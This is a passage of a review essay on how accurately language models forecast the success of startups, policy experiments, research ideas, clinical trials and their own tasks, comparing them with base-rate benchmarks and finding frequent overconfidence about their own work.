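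Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Wang and colleagues' improved system, which combined a language model with a conventional statistical method, was right 80% of the time on a sample with four failures for every success. Predicting failure for every startup would have been equally accurate. Unlike that rule, the system identified some of the successes, but its accuracy figure doesn't reflect this difference.

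### When the prompt states the base rate

*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) tested models on data with a realistic success rate and asked them for probabilities. It linked 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a site where users vote on new products, to startup funding records. Within 18 months, 528 launches (0.78%) had led to a Series A round, usually a startup's first large investment from venture capital firms.

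Three Gemini models estimated the chance of a Series A for each of 6,753 launches. The prompt gave them 11 facts about each launch, including the product category, the number of votes and comments, and the team size, but no name or description. It also gave the share of launches that lead to a Series A, which is only 0.78%.

The table compares them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns from past cases how much weight to give each fact. Average precision scores a ranking, with most weight on the top of the list.

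| Forecaster | Average probability | Success–failure pairs in the right order | Average precision | Series A rounds among its top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | not reported | 82.5% | 0.044 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | 71.3% | 0.034 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5% | 72.5% | 0.023 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 69.7% | 0.022 | 3 |
| Random order | 0.8% | 50% | 0.008 | 0.4 on average |

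The models' average probabilities were within about half a percentage point of the true rate. But the prompt included that rate, so a model could get the average right by copying it. Without a run that left the rate out, nobody can tell what the models would have estimated on their own. The newer Gemini models' averages fell below the true rate, and Ihlamur and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made these models too cautious.

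The models ranked launches much better than chance, though less well than logistic regression overall. Only 53 of the launches led to a Series A, so the differences in average precision could easily be due to chance, and the counts of 5 and 6 in the top 50 differ by only one startup. Logistic regression also had the large advantage of learning from 47,071 other launches with known outcomes, while the models got one number and no examples.

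The better ranking came with worse probabilities. Ihlamur and colleagues weighted the training data as if half of all launches led to a Series A, to help logistic regression learn from so few successes. The cutoff that worked best for picking out the successes was 0.97, but a launch with that score had a far lower than 97% chance of funding. The weighting doesn't harm the ranking, for the same reason that the two cafés kept their order at either base rate.

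A single base rate also hides differences between narrower classes. Nearly 3% of launches in the category for programming interfaces led to a Series A, almost four times the overall rate. The rate also varied by year. It was 1.29% for launches in 2020, during a boom in startup investment, and 0.50% for those in 2022. The models were given each launch's broad category and quarter, but were not told how far these should move the estimate from 0.78%. This may explain some of the gap in ranking, since logistic regression could learn such differences from the data.

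### Raising money and staying in business

Kickstarter pledges and Series A rounds measure whether a venture attracted money, not whether it survived. A persuasive pitch helps bring in money, and a model trained on human writing may be good at predicting what people will find persuasive. Whether the company is still trading five years later depends more on costs, competitors and events that no pitch mentions.

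In preregistered experiments, Kleinert and colleagues gave models 171 real venture pitches and asked them to evaluate the ventures as investments and predict whether they would survive. They compared the answers with the money raised, the ventures' later survival and the judgments of human investors.

The models' evaluations matched the fundraising results well. Their survival predictions also looked accurate, but largely because some of the ventures appeared in the models' training data. Companies that last for years generate news stories, reviews and job adverts, and a model trained on these may "predict" survival without using anything in the pitch. The money had also been raised before the experiments, so the live Kickstarter tournament is better evidence that models can predict fundraising.

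Kleinert and colleagues also varied the other information in the prompt. Adding scientific findings, context or other people's views could improve the evaluations, but it could also make the models follow the crowd or stay too close to a figure they had been given, as people do. This complicates any experiment that puts a base rate in the prompt, because a forecast that moves toward the base rate may reflect good use of the evidence or a tendency to move toward any number in the prompt. A second version of the prompt with an irrelevant number would help to tell these apart.

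Studies of human investors also suggest that raising money and doing well later have partly different causes. *Content vs. Design in Startup Pitch Decks* describes a randomised trial with nearly 35,000 investors, in which the visual design of a startup's slides had an effect separate from the quality of the content. Jang and Kaplan (2025) found that a startup's market and product explained large later funding rounds and long-term outcomes better than they explained the first investment. They take this to mean that venture capitalists give too much weight to the team when they first invest. If they are right, a model that predicted first investments perfectly would reproduce that mistake.

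The same caution applies to Katcharovski's *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, in which language models scored 600 pitches from the television show *Shark Tank* on eight factors. A statistical model trained on the scores predicted with 85% accuracy whether the investors on the show offered a deal. How good that accuracy is depends on what share of the pitches got an offer. The outcome is also a decision that a few investors made on camera, and some of them may have been wrong about the business.

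The inside view may therefore work unusually well for predicting fundraising. Suppose 60% of ventures that get funded have a polished pitch, against 20% of ventures that don't get funded. A polished pitch then triples the odds of funding. But if 50% of ventures that survive have one, against 45% of those that close, it raises a 10% chance of survival only to 11%. A model that learned how much a polished pitch matters from fundraising results would be far too confident when predicting survival.

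### Probabilities for complete plans

No study here gave models complete business plans, asked for the probability of success without mentioning a base rate, and scored the answers on a sample with a realistic success rate. Such a study would test what happens when a founder uploads a 20-page plan and asks whether it will work. Researchers have also given models similar past startups with known outcomes, but this supplies the reference class that the founder's question leaves out.

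Nearly all the large samples consist of technology startups, and in VCBench a profitable company worth $50 million would not count as a success. Someone who wants to open a café or a repair shop needs the survival rate of small local businesses, and a model that is well calibrated about billion-dollar software companies may estimate that rate poorly. Much of the evidence on startups also comes from overlapping groups of authors, since *SSFF* and *PHBench* each share two authors with *VCBench*.

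Ihlamur and colleagues could easily rerun their test without the sentence that gives the 0.78% rate. If the average estimate stayed near 1%, the models would be supplying roughly the right base rate themselves, at least for launches described by a few numbers. If it rose to 10% or 20%, that would mean the models' accurate averages came from being given the rate.

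## Research and policy plans scored against results

Many researchers publish a dated plan before they start, which founders rarely do. Economists who run experiments often describe them in a public registry before they have results, stating whom they will study, what they will do and which outcomes they will measure. Some add a pre-analysis plan, which also fixes the statistical methods. Once the results appear, anyone can compare them with a forecast made from these documents alone. Many of the experiments test policies, such as tutoring programmes or help for job seekers, so these records can show how well models judge both research and policy plans.

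### Forecasting what a policy will do

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave such documents to six models without web access and asked how large the effects would be. For each question, the models gave an average forecast and a range. Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the registrations, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. One question asks by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers will change the share of a shop's visitors who buy something.

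To compare effects on purchases with effects on test scores, Vivalt converted them all into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely an outcome varies from person to person. If pupils' scores have an SD of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points.

The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. Each model's score includes only papers that came out after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, that leaves 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. The table compares all the forecasters on those 21 papers. The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better, and each paper has equal weight regardless of its number of questions.

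| Forecaster | Mean squared error (21 papers) | Error after removing sampling noise (19 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Zero effect every time | 0.040 | 0.038 |

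The second-to-last row gives the results of a simple outside-view forecast. For every outcome in a paper, the forecast is the average effect in the other 20 papers. Like Ana's forecasts for the ten plans, it uses no details of the individual case.

GPT-6 Astra's squared error is 39% lower than this benchmark's. The gap is smaller after taking square roots, with a typical error of about 0.15 SD for Astra and 0.19 for the benchmark. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the effect measured in an experiment with few participants can be some way from the true one. In the 19 papers where Vivalt could estimate and subtract this noise, Astra's squared error was 55% lower than the benchmark's.

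The benchmark is crude because its reference class groups AI tutoring in Sierra Leone with property tax appeals and nursing home admissions. It does only slightly better than always predicting no effect. But it has one unfair advantage because it uses results nobody could have known when the forecasts were due.

A forecaster taking the outside view seriously would use a narrower reference class, such as earlier trials of tutoring. Vivalt approximated this with an older collection of development studies, predicting each study from the others of the same intervention and outcome. With the older effects rescaled to the size of those in the 21 new papers, the squared error was again 0.035. But the samples are different, and Astra's lead over this benchmark could be due to chance (p = 0.12). On the 32 papers released since February, the four newer models that qualified had statistically significant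 leads.

The models beat the crude benchmark, so their forecasts use more information than the average effect of an economics experiment. A model could forecast the Sierra Leone trial from what tutoring programmes usually achieve, which is a better outside view than that average, or from the hours of tutoring and the pupils' starting level, which is the inside view. The scores don't show which view the models take, and prompting them for a structured reference class made no systematic difference.

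### The size and certainty of the forecasts

An overoptimistic planner expects effects that are too large. One check for this is the slope of a line fitted to forecasts and results. With a slope of 1, raising the forecast by 0.10 SD goes with a reported effect that is 0.10 SD higher on average. On the 21 papers, the slope was 0.86 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. Their forecasts were slightly too spread out, and moving them about a tenth of the way toward the average would roughly correct this. The publisher in Kahneman and Tversky's example had to move his sales forecast 40% of the way toward the average.

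The slope doesn't measure constant bias, so a model that placed every effect 0.05 SD too high would still have a slope of 1. Vivalt also grouped the forecasts by size, compared each group's average forecast with its average result, and judged the models relatively well calibrated on that basis.

Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty well. Each model gave ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For those five, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, close enough to 80% for chance to explain the difference. GPT-5.1's ranges contained it only 65% of the time.

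Good coverage alone is fairly easy to achieve, since someone could also be right 80% of the time by giving every study the same wide range, based on the spread of effects in other papers. The models did better than that, because their errors were generally larger where their ranges were wider. Some of this pattern may come from wider ranges for small, noisy studies, and some from wider ranges for policies whose effects are hard to predict.

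The ranges matter to a funder looking for a few large successes. Choosing the top 10% of effects by the upper end of the range instead of the average forecast would change 21% to 40% of the choices, depending on the model. Not all of those changes would be improvements, because a noisy study also has a high upper end.

### What the models could have known, and what they never saw

Some results may have leaked into the models' training data, because researchers often present findings long before they publish a paper. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, academic CVs and news coverage, and excluded a paper entirely if any of its findings might have been disclosed. Vivalt also asked the models whether they remembered any results. They reported remembering none from the papers kept in the study but some from the excluded papers, so the question can detect at least some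 leaks.

The most convincing check removes the papers whose results a model forecast best, since any leaked results should be among them. After Vivalt removed about half the papers this way, every model still beat the benchmark on the rest.

Some registrations also contained pilot results, which make forecasting easier. Three papers with pilot findings supplied 611 of the 862 recent questions. Each paper counts equally, so leaving out these three hardly changed Astra's lead (0.023 against 0.038), and the evidence on Astra is closer to 21 observations than to 862.

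Selection is harder to deal with. Claude wrote 14,103 questions from the registrations, but only about a tenth reached the final sample. Most of the others were dropped because they couldn't be matched to a result in the paper. If researchers tend to leave out disappointing outcomes, the models were never tested on many of them. Vivalt also favoured detailed registrations, and studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast. Policies that collapsed before anyone could measure their effects are missing altogether.

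Registrations also contain little like the founders' claims that may have made models too hopeful about startups. They list outcomes, sample sizes and statistical tests to stop researchers from changing their story later. Grant applications and ministries' policy papers, by contrast, are written to persuade readers that a plan will succeed. Vivalt's results show that models can forecast policy effects well from a neutral description, but they don't show how much a persuasive one would change the forecasts.

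### Simulating the people a policy is meant to change

Another way to forecast an experiment is to have a model play the participants. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) did this for 70 preregistered US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. GPT-4 played a representative sample of Americans answering each version of a survey, and the difference between the simulated answers was the predicted effect.

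GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlation was lower but comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

The predicted effects were still too large, which measures of correlation and ranking don't penalise. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, a model that predicts 3, 6 and 9 has a perfect correlation. It identifies the best message but predicts three times the real benefit, which could make a campaign look worth its cost when it isn't.

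Newer models may exaggerate less than GPT-4. Vivalt's slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 are consistent with that, but Vivalt asked for the effects directly, so either the models or the method could explain the difference. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) also asked GPT-4 directly, in *Can large language models help predict results*. Its forecasts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

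Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that how closely a simulation's answers resemble those of real people is a poor guide to how accurately it estimates treatment effects. Researchers often rely on this resemblance when they have no experiment to check against. Li and Ji simulated a study of 11 messages about climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Across countries, models and prompts, the correlation between errors in the simulated answers and errors in the estimated effects was only 0.10.

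A simulation can predict each group's average closely and still misjudge the effect of a message. Suppose average support for a carbon tax is 60 out of 100 among people who see no message and 63 among those who see one. A simulation that predicts 58 and 66 is within 3 points for both groups, but it puts the effect of the message at 8 points when the true effect is 3.

The language models Li and Ji tested missed the true effects by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the error of standard regressions fitted to the human data, although the models' simulated answers were almost as realistic as the regressions'. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers, which showed each model real answers from similar people, increased the error in the effects in eight of nine comparisons. When Claude 3 Haiku predicted what people would do rather than say, that prompt raised the error from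 8 points to 44.

These findings don't contradict those in *Nature*, where Ashokkumar and colleagues compared simulated effects with real ones instead of relying on realism. Li and Ji also used small, older models. But their results on behaviour matter for policy, because most policies aim to change what people do. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11 among the human participants, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. A planner relying on those simulations could therefore overestimate how much persuading people would change their behaviour.

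Li and Ji told the models that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes. This general fact about past interventions reduced the error for one message by 2 points, barely changed it for a second and increased it by 8 points for a third, whose effect the model was already underestimating. A downward correction that is right on average can still worsen a forecast that is already too low.

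### Picking the better research idea

Some studies test whether models can predict which of two research ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), models read descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and predicted which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

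GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, but they asked about each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model chose a different idea the second time. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 chose inconsistently on 20% of the pairs, for example, it was right on about 65% of the others. It may therefore have had some ability to judge the ideas, and a tendency to favour whichever came first or whichever came second.

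Accuracy rose to 77% when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas with known winners. Training it instead on its own written reasoning about the same pairs produced no improvement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports gains in much smaller models from training similar to that on known winners.

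The fine-tuned system's accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it doesn't seem to have relied on always picking the newer one. That shortcut would often work, because papers usually report new methods that beat old ones. The system also reached 63.6% accuracy on a set of unpublished projects that no model could have read about.

Human experts found the task hard too. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five researchers was right 22 times, about chance level, while the fine-tuned system was right 29 times. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 27.

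As with the Kickstarter projects, a model can pick the winner without knowing how often ideas succeed, but a lab deciding whether to spend six months on an idea also needs to know how likely it is to work.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without web access, on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question describes the set-up of a real experiment, and the model has to say what happened. The experiments come from papers published after March 2025.

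The models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. These figures are low partly because only 40% of the questions are multiple choice, while the others ask for a number within a set range or a written explanation. Even so, guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn roughly 10% to 13% overall, so the weakest models scored little better than guessing.

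The models also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. Neither rating tracked their accuracy, which stayed around 20% whether they called a result easy or impossible to predict. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered impossible to predict to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. That top group must have been no more than about a fifth of the questions, or the experts' overall score would have been higher than 20%.

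The models were more accurate on questions that the experts had rated as predictable, but they couldn't tell which questions those were. A lab using such a model to choose experiments would do better to ask a scientist, rather than the model, which of its forecasts to believe.

This looks very different from Vivalt's finding that wider ranges went with larger errors. One reason may be that the models Sehwag and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than most of Vivalt's. Another may be that a rating from 1 to 5 is vaguer than a range meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The subject may also matter. Most effects in economics experiments are small, so a forecaster who knows nothing about a policy can still give a sensible range. But the yield of a new chemical reaction and the firing rate of a neuron have no common scale, and there is no obvious reference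 class to use.

*SciPredict* also tested whether models can supply relevant knowledge themselves. Background notes written by experts, mostly from earlier studies, raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while notes the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. Yet the models already had more than 70% of the facts in the experts' notes, and nearly all the models did worse when the researchers removed those facts from the notes. Like Fox before Kahneman questioned him, the models had useful knowledge that they didn't connect to the forecast, but asking them to write down what was relevant wasn't enough to fix this.

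### Whether published science teaches inflated success rates

Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that the text language models learn from contains too many successes, because researchers often don't publish failed experiments. A model may then predict that a new proposal will succeed because most of the studies in its training data did.

The strongest evidence that journals distort the record is a comparison by Scheel and colleagues, which Lee cites. They found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap. But a model that took its base rate for psychology experiments from ordinary papers could overestimate the success rate of new plans by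 a factor of two.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to measure the distortion across fields by subtracting the share of findings that hold up from the share that papers present as successful. In psychology, about 92% of papers report success, but only 36% of findings held up in a well-known set of 100 replications, a gap of 56 percentage points. The estimated gap is 60 points in drug discovery and 35 in cancer biology. These are rough figures from fields chosen because their problems are well documented, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

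Both papers show that the literature is biased, but neither tests whether models are. Models are also trained on text about failure, since the published literature includes the statement, quoted by Lee, that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never reach approval. A model could learn from thousands of individual papers to expect success and also learn the actual failure rate. Which of the two affects its forecast may depend on the prompt.

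Most of the tests described so far couldn't detect the bias, because their outcomes also come from papers. If 96% of published studies report success, someone predicting a published study's result should expect success. Applying that inflated rate is a mistake only when the question covers all the studies people start. Preregistration doesn't remove the problem from Vivalt's data, since the sample still depends on someone writing up the results.

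The exaggerated effects in the *Nature* study and Vivalt's slopes of slightly less than 1 both fit the hypothesis, but neither supports it strongly. Simulated participants may overreact to a message for reasons unrelated to publication bias, and any forecaster who overestimates the differences between studies will have a slope below 1.

### Testing the idea on clinical trials

Clinical trials are a better test, because companies and universities register them in advance and many fail. Lee proposes taking 200 to 500 completed trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and giving several models only what was known at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Each model would estimate the trial's chance of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chances of the trials that failed, but hasn't run the experiment.

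The design should use trials whose results came out after the models' training cutoff, because the models may have read earlier results. The better measure is the average estimate for all the trials compared with the share that succeeded, because even a calibrated forecaster will give a high chance of success to some trials that fail.

The closest existing test solves the first problem. For *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,462 questions about drug trials, in two sets. Most ask whether patients on the treatment did significantly better than the comparison group. They used automated searches to remove any trial whose results had appeared anywhere before a cutoff date. When researchers checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, spending hours on some of them, the only doubtful case involved a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

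Simple statistical methods and small neural networks did about as well as language models on these questions, and sometimes better. As with the Product Hunt launches, the simpler methods could learn from thousands of past cases with known outcomes, which served directly as a reference class.

But accuracy alone doesn't answer Lee's question. A model that is right 60% of the time could err mostly by predicting success, mostly by predicting failure, or equally in both directions. Researchers could use *CT Open*'s data to check, by comparing the share of trials a model predicts will succeed with the share that did.

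Company figures have a similar limitation. Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.65 at telling successful trials from failures, and 0.84 after fine-tuning on scientific literature and the findings of 430 trials. Each score is the share of success–failure pairs in which the model gave the successful trial the higher chance of success, so it doesn't show whether the model's estimates are too high overall.

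Drug companies have a standard outside view, the average success rate for each phase of testing. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) rightly used those averages as its benchmark. But its forecasts came from a specialised model trained on labelled trials. That model belongs to the BERT family, an older and much smaller kind of language model, so the forecasts show little about how a general assistant would evaluate a researcher's protocol.

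### Government projects

No published test seems to have scored language models' forecasts of the cost, schedule or delivery of government projects. This is a large gap, because human planners have the longest record of using the outside view on such projects. Vivalt's experiments don't fill it, because they measure the effects of a policy once researchers have put it in place, while a new railway or benefits system can fail by opening six years late or never opening.

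No such test exists, although the data for one do. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares cost overruns in 11,011 projects of 23 types, measured from the final decision to invest. Nuclear waste storage projects did worst, costing on average 3.3 times their estimates, while the best type had an average overrun of about 1%. A model that applied these averages would barely adjust the budget for the best type but would more than triple the one for a nuclear waste store, even if both plans were equally careful.

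## Models forecasting their own work

Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. In most of the studies so far, models judged other people's work. A model asked whether it can prove a theorem or fix a bug is forecasting its own work, so it could make the same mistake people make about their own tasks.

Overconfidence alone wouldn't show that a new model commits the planning fallacy, because the model has no track record to ignore. Its training data may describe earlier models, but it was collected before anyone could record the new model's own successes and failures.

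### A hundred open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using differential equations. The list could include only conjectures that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. On 12 August 2026, it stated a probability for each conjecture, and the same model family then worked on them until 1 September.

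The researchers dropped eight conjectures that had been settled before the forecasts and five with faulty statements. For the remaining 87, the model's average probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, with proofs checked in the proof-checking language Lean. Solving nine open conjectures in three weeks is remarkable, but it is only a sixth of what the forecasts implied.

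The model's Brier score was 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10.3% every time about 0.093:

(9 × 0.897² + 78 × 0.103²) ÷ 87 ≈ 0.093

This last comparison is unfair because nobody knew the 10.3% rate until the work was over. But the outside view didn't need to be that precise. A forecaster who guessed 30% for every conjecture, almost three times the true rate, would still have scored 0.131.

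The model was better at ranking conjectures. Across all pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, it had given the solved one the higher probability 71% of the time (a ranking score of 0.714). It solved 3 of the 61 conjectures it had rated below 70%, and 6 of the 26 it had rated higher. Subtracting 51 percentage points from every forecast would correct the average without changing the order. The Brier score would then be about 0.088, slightly better than the score from always forecasting 10.3%.

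Even the ranking result is uncertain. Five of the nine solved conjectures belong to two groups of closely related problems, so the nine successes amount to about six independent ones. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links in a slightly larger set of 92 conjectures, the plausible range for the ranking score ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). They also don't report how much effort went into each conjecture. If the model spent more effort on the ones it had rated highly, that alone could have made its ranking look better.

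According to the researchers, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from a simpler statement, which still needs a proof. The model estimated an 85% chance that it would settle one conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the problem to the signs of two explicit expressions but couldn't finish the proof. This resembles the inside view of a project, in which a clear route to the goal makes the remaining steps look easier than they are. Taking the outside view would mean checking how often promising reductions have led to proofs.

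### How selection widens the gap

The gap between 62% and 10% exaggerates how overconfident the model is in general, because the list contains only problems that it rated at 50% or more. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems and the model has a 10% chance of solving each. It rates 900 of them at 5% and, by mistake, the other 100 at 55%. Its average forecast is exactly right:

(900 × 5% + 100 × 55%) ÷ 1,000 = 10%

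But the only problems it rates above 50% are the 100 mistakes. Its forecasts for these problems average 55%, while it solves about 10% of them, because selecting problems with high forecasts also selects those whose forecasts are too high.

The request for exactly 100 problems may have added to this. If the model could find only 20 that it would probably solve, it had to inflate its estimates for the other 80 or return a short list. Almost half of the 87 forecasts were between 50% and 59%, just above the minimum.

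Selection doesn't justify the forecasts' errors, because a calibrated forecaster who says 55% is right 55% of the time however anyone picks the cases. Selection also happens outside experiments. Founders start the businesses that look most promising to them, so people tend to carry out plans they have overrated.

### Predicting success at coding tasks

Models are also overconfident about tasks they didn't choose. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had them try. They warned the models in the prompt that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very costly mistake. Every model still overestimated how many problems it would solve, although most were better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely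 they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the other two families showed no such trend.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks that required changes across several files of real software. Before each attempt, a second copy of the model read the task and the existing code, then estimated the chance of success. The table compares these results with those for the conjectures.

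| Model and task | Average estimate | Success rate | Pairs in the right order | Brier score | Brier score of giving the success rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software | 70% | 35% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, software | 99% | 22% | 53% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software | 64% | 27% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | 62% | 10% | 71% | 0.35 | 0.09 |

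All four models would have scored better if they had forecast their own overall success rate every time. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were all so close to certain that they contained almost no information.

The problem persisted when a copy of the model reviewed the finished fix, with average estimates still between 61% and 77%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, which is similar to a premortem, lowered the estimates. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about 11 points for fixes that worked and 12 points for fixes that failed, so the instruction made it less confident without helping it tell good fixes from bad ones. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed fixes, but with so few tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

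Newer models err in different directions. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs from scratch and then guess their own test scores. GPT-5.6 Sol usually guessed too high, while Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than ten points. On one very large program, both judged that the work had gone badly and guessed around 70%, but scored 7% and 14.5%.

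### Learning from a record of failures

If overconfidence comes from a missing track record, supplying one should reduce it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for a wrong one, and could decline any contract. Before deciding, it estimated its chance of success. All earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

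The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would therefore break even on average. They repeated the experiment with 512 different sequences of contracts.

The average estimate stayed above 50% for every model, even at the ninth contract. This may be reasonable, because eight results are a small sample. Suppose a model starts at 80% and gives that estimate as much weight as ten past attempts, eight of them successful. If it then succeeds four times and fails four times, it has 12 successes in 18 attempts, so its estimate should fall to 67%. But GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly changed, which is hard to justify unless the model had very strong grounds for its first estimate.

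Some models changed their decisions much more than their estimates. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and made almost nothing. Sonnet hadn't become better at telling which tasks it could solve, so its gain came mainly from declining more offers. The researchers attribute the larger change in decisions to risk aversion, since a small drop in confidence is enough to make a cautious model start declining risky offers.

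Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the planning fallacy, because the models could see their own results. GPT-4.1 carried on despite them, much like Kahneman's committee. Sonnet 3.5 used its record when deciding, but its stated probabilities remained too high. Both models are old, and the researchers had turned off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances.

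### How long the work will take

People usually underestimate how long their work will take, but language models often overestimate it. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would take on 68 short tasks, from writing a haiku to building a small program, and then timed them. On average, GPT-5 estimated about seven times the actual duration and GPT-4o more than four times. The other two, both small open models, tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no clear relationship with the actual times.

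Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from their training data how long tasks take people, but have no information about their own speed, which depends partly on the hardware they run on. If so, GPT-5 was using a human reference class to estimate its own work. One test fits this explanation: when GPT-5 ran at its highest reasoning effort, which makes it slower, its typical overestimate was 3.8 times the actual duration, compared with 7.8 times at the lowest effort. The estimates looked better mainly because the model was running closer to human speed.

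Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found smaller errors in newer models on 222 longer tasks, including programming, office work and research. The ratios in the table are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few extreme forecasts.

| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Forecast ÷ actual time | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
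| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

In a separate test, Sol and the earlier Claude Fable 5 predicted that a skilled professional would take three to four times as long as they would, so they weren't simply quoting durations from a human reference class. They may have started from those durations and adjusted too little, as human planners do with safety margins. On short tasks, they predicted they would be no faster than a person, which could explain why they overestimated so much on tasks lasting seconds.

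When models estimate the cost of their own work, they make the more familiar error of guessing too low. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to inspect 500 software problems and predict how many tokens they would use to fix each one. Companies bill for tokens, so the models were in effect forecasting a budget. All eight underestimated their token use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39.

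The two errors may have a common cause. A model's training data contains many statements about how many hours a job takes a person, but probably few about how many tokens it takes an agent. Most of those tokens come from the model rereading its growing history at every step, which a list of planned steps doesn't show. Estimates of how long a person would take are also a poor guide to token use. On about 7% of the problems that experts expected a programmer to fix within 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average problem rated at over an hour.

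A record of past runs would supply the missing reference class. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own token use with a simple rule that always predicts the median of earlier runs of the same kind. For two models on two sets of tasks, the models' average errors were only 6% to 18% smaller than the rule's. Most of those predictions came after the work had started, so this is weak evidence about forecasts made in advance.

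### Why other people's plans are different

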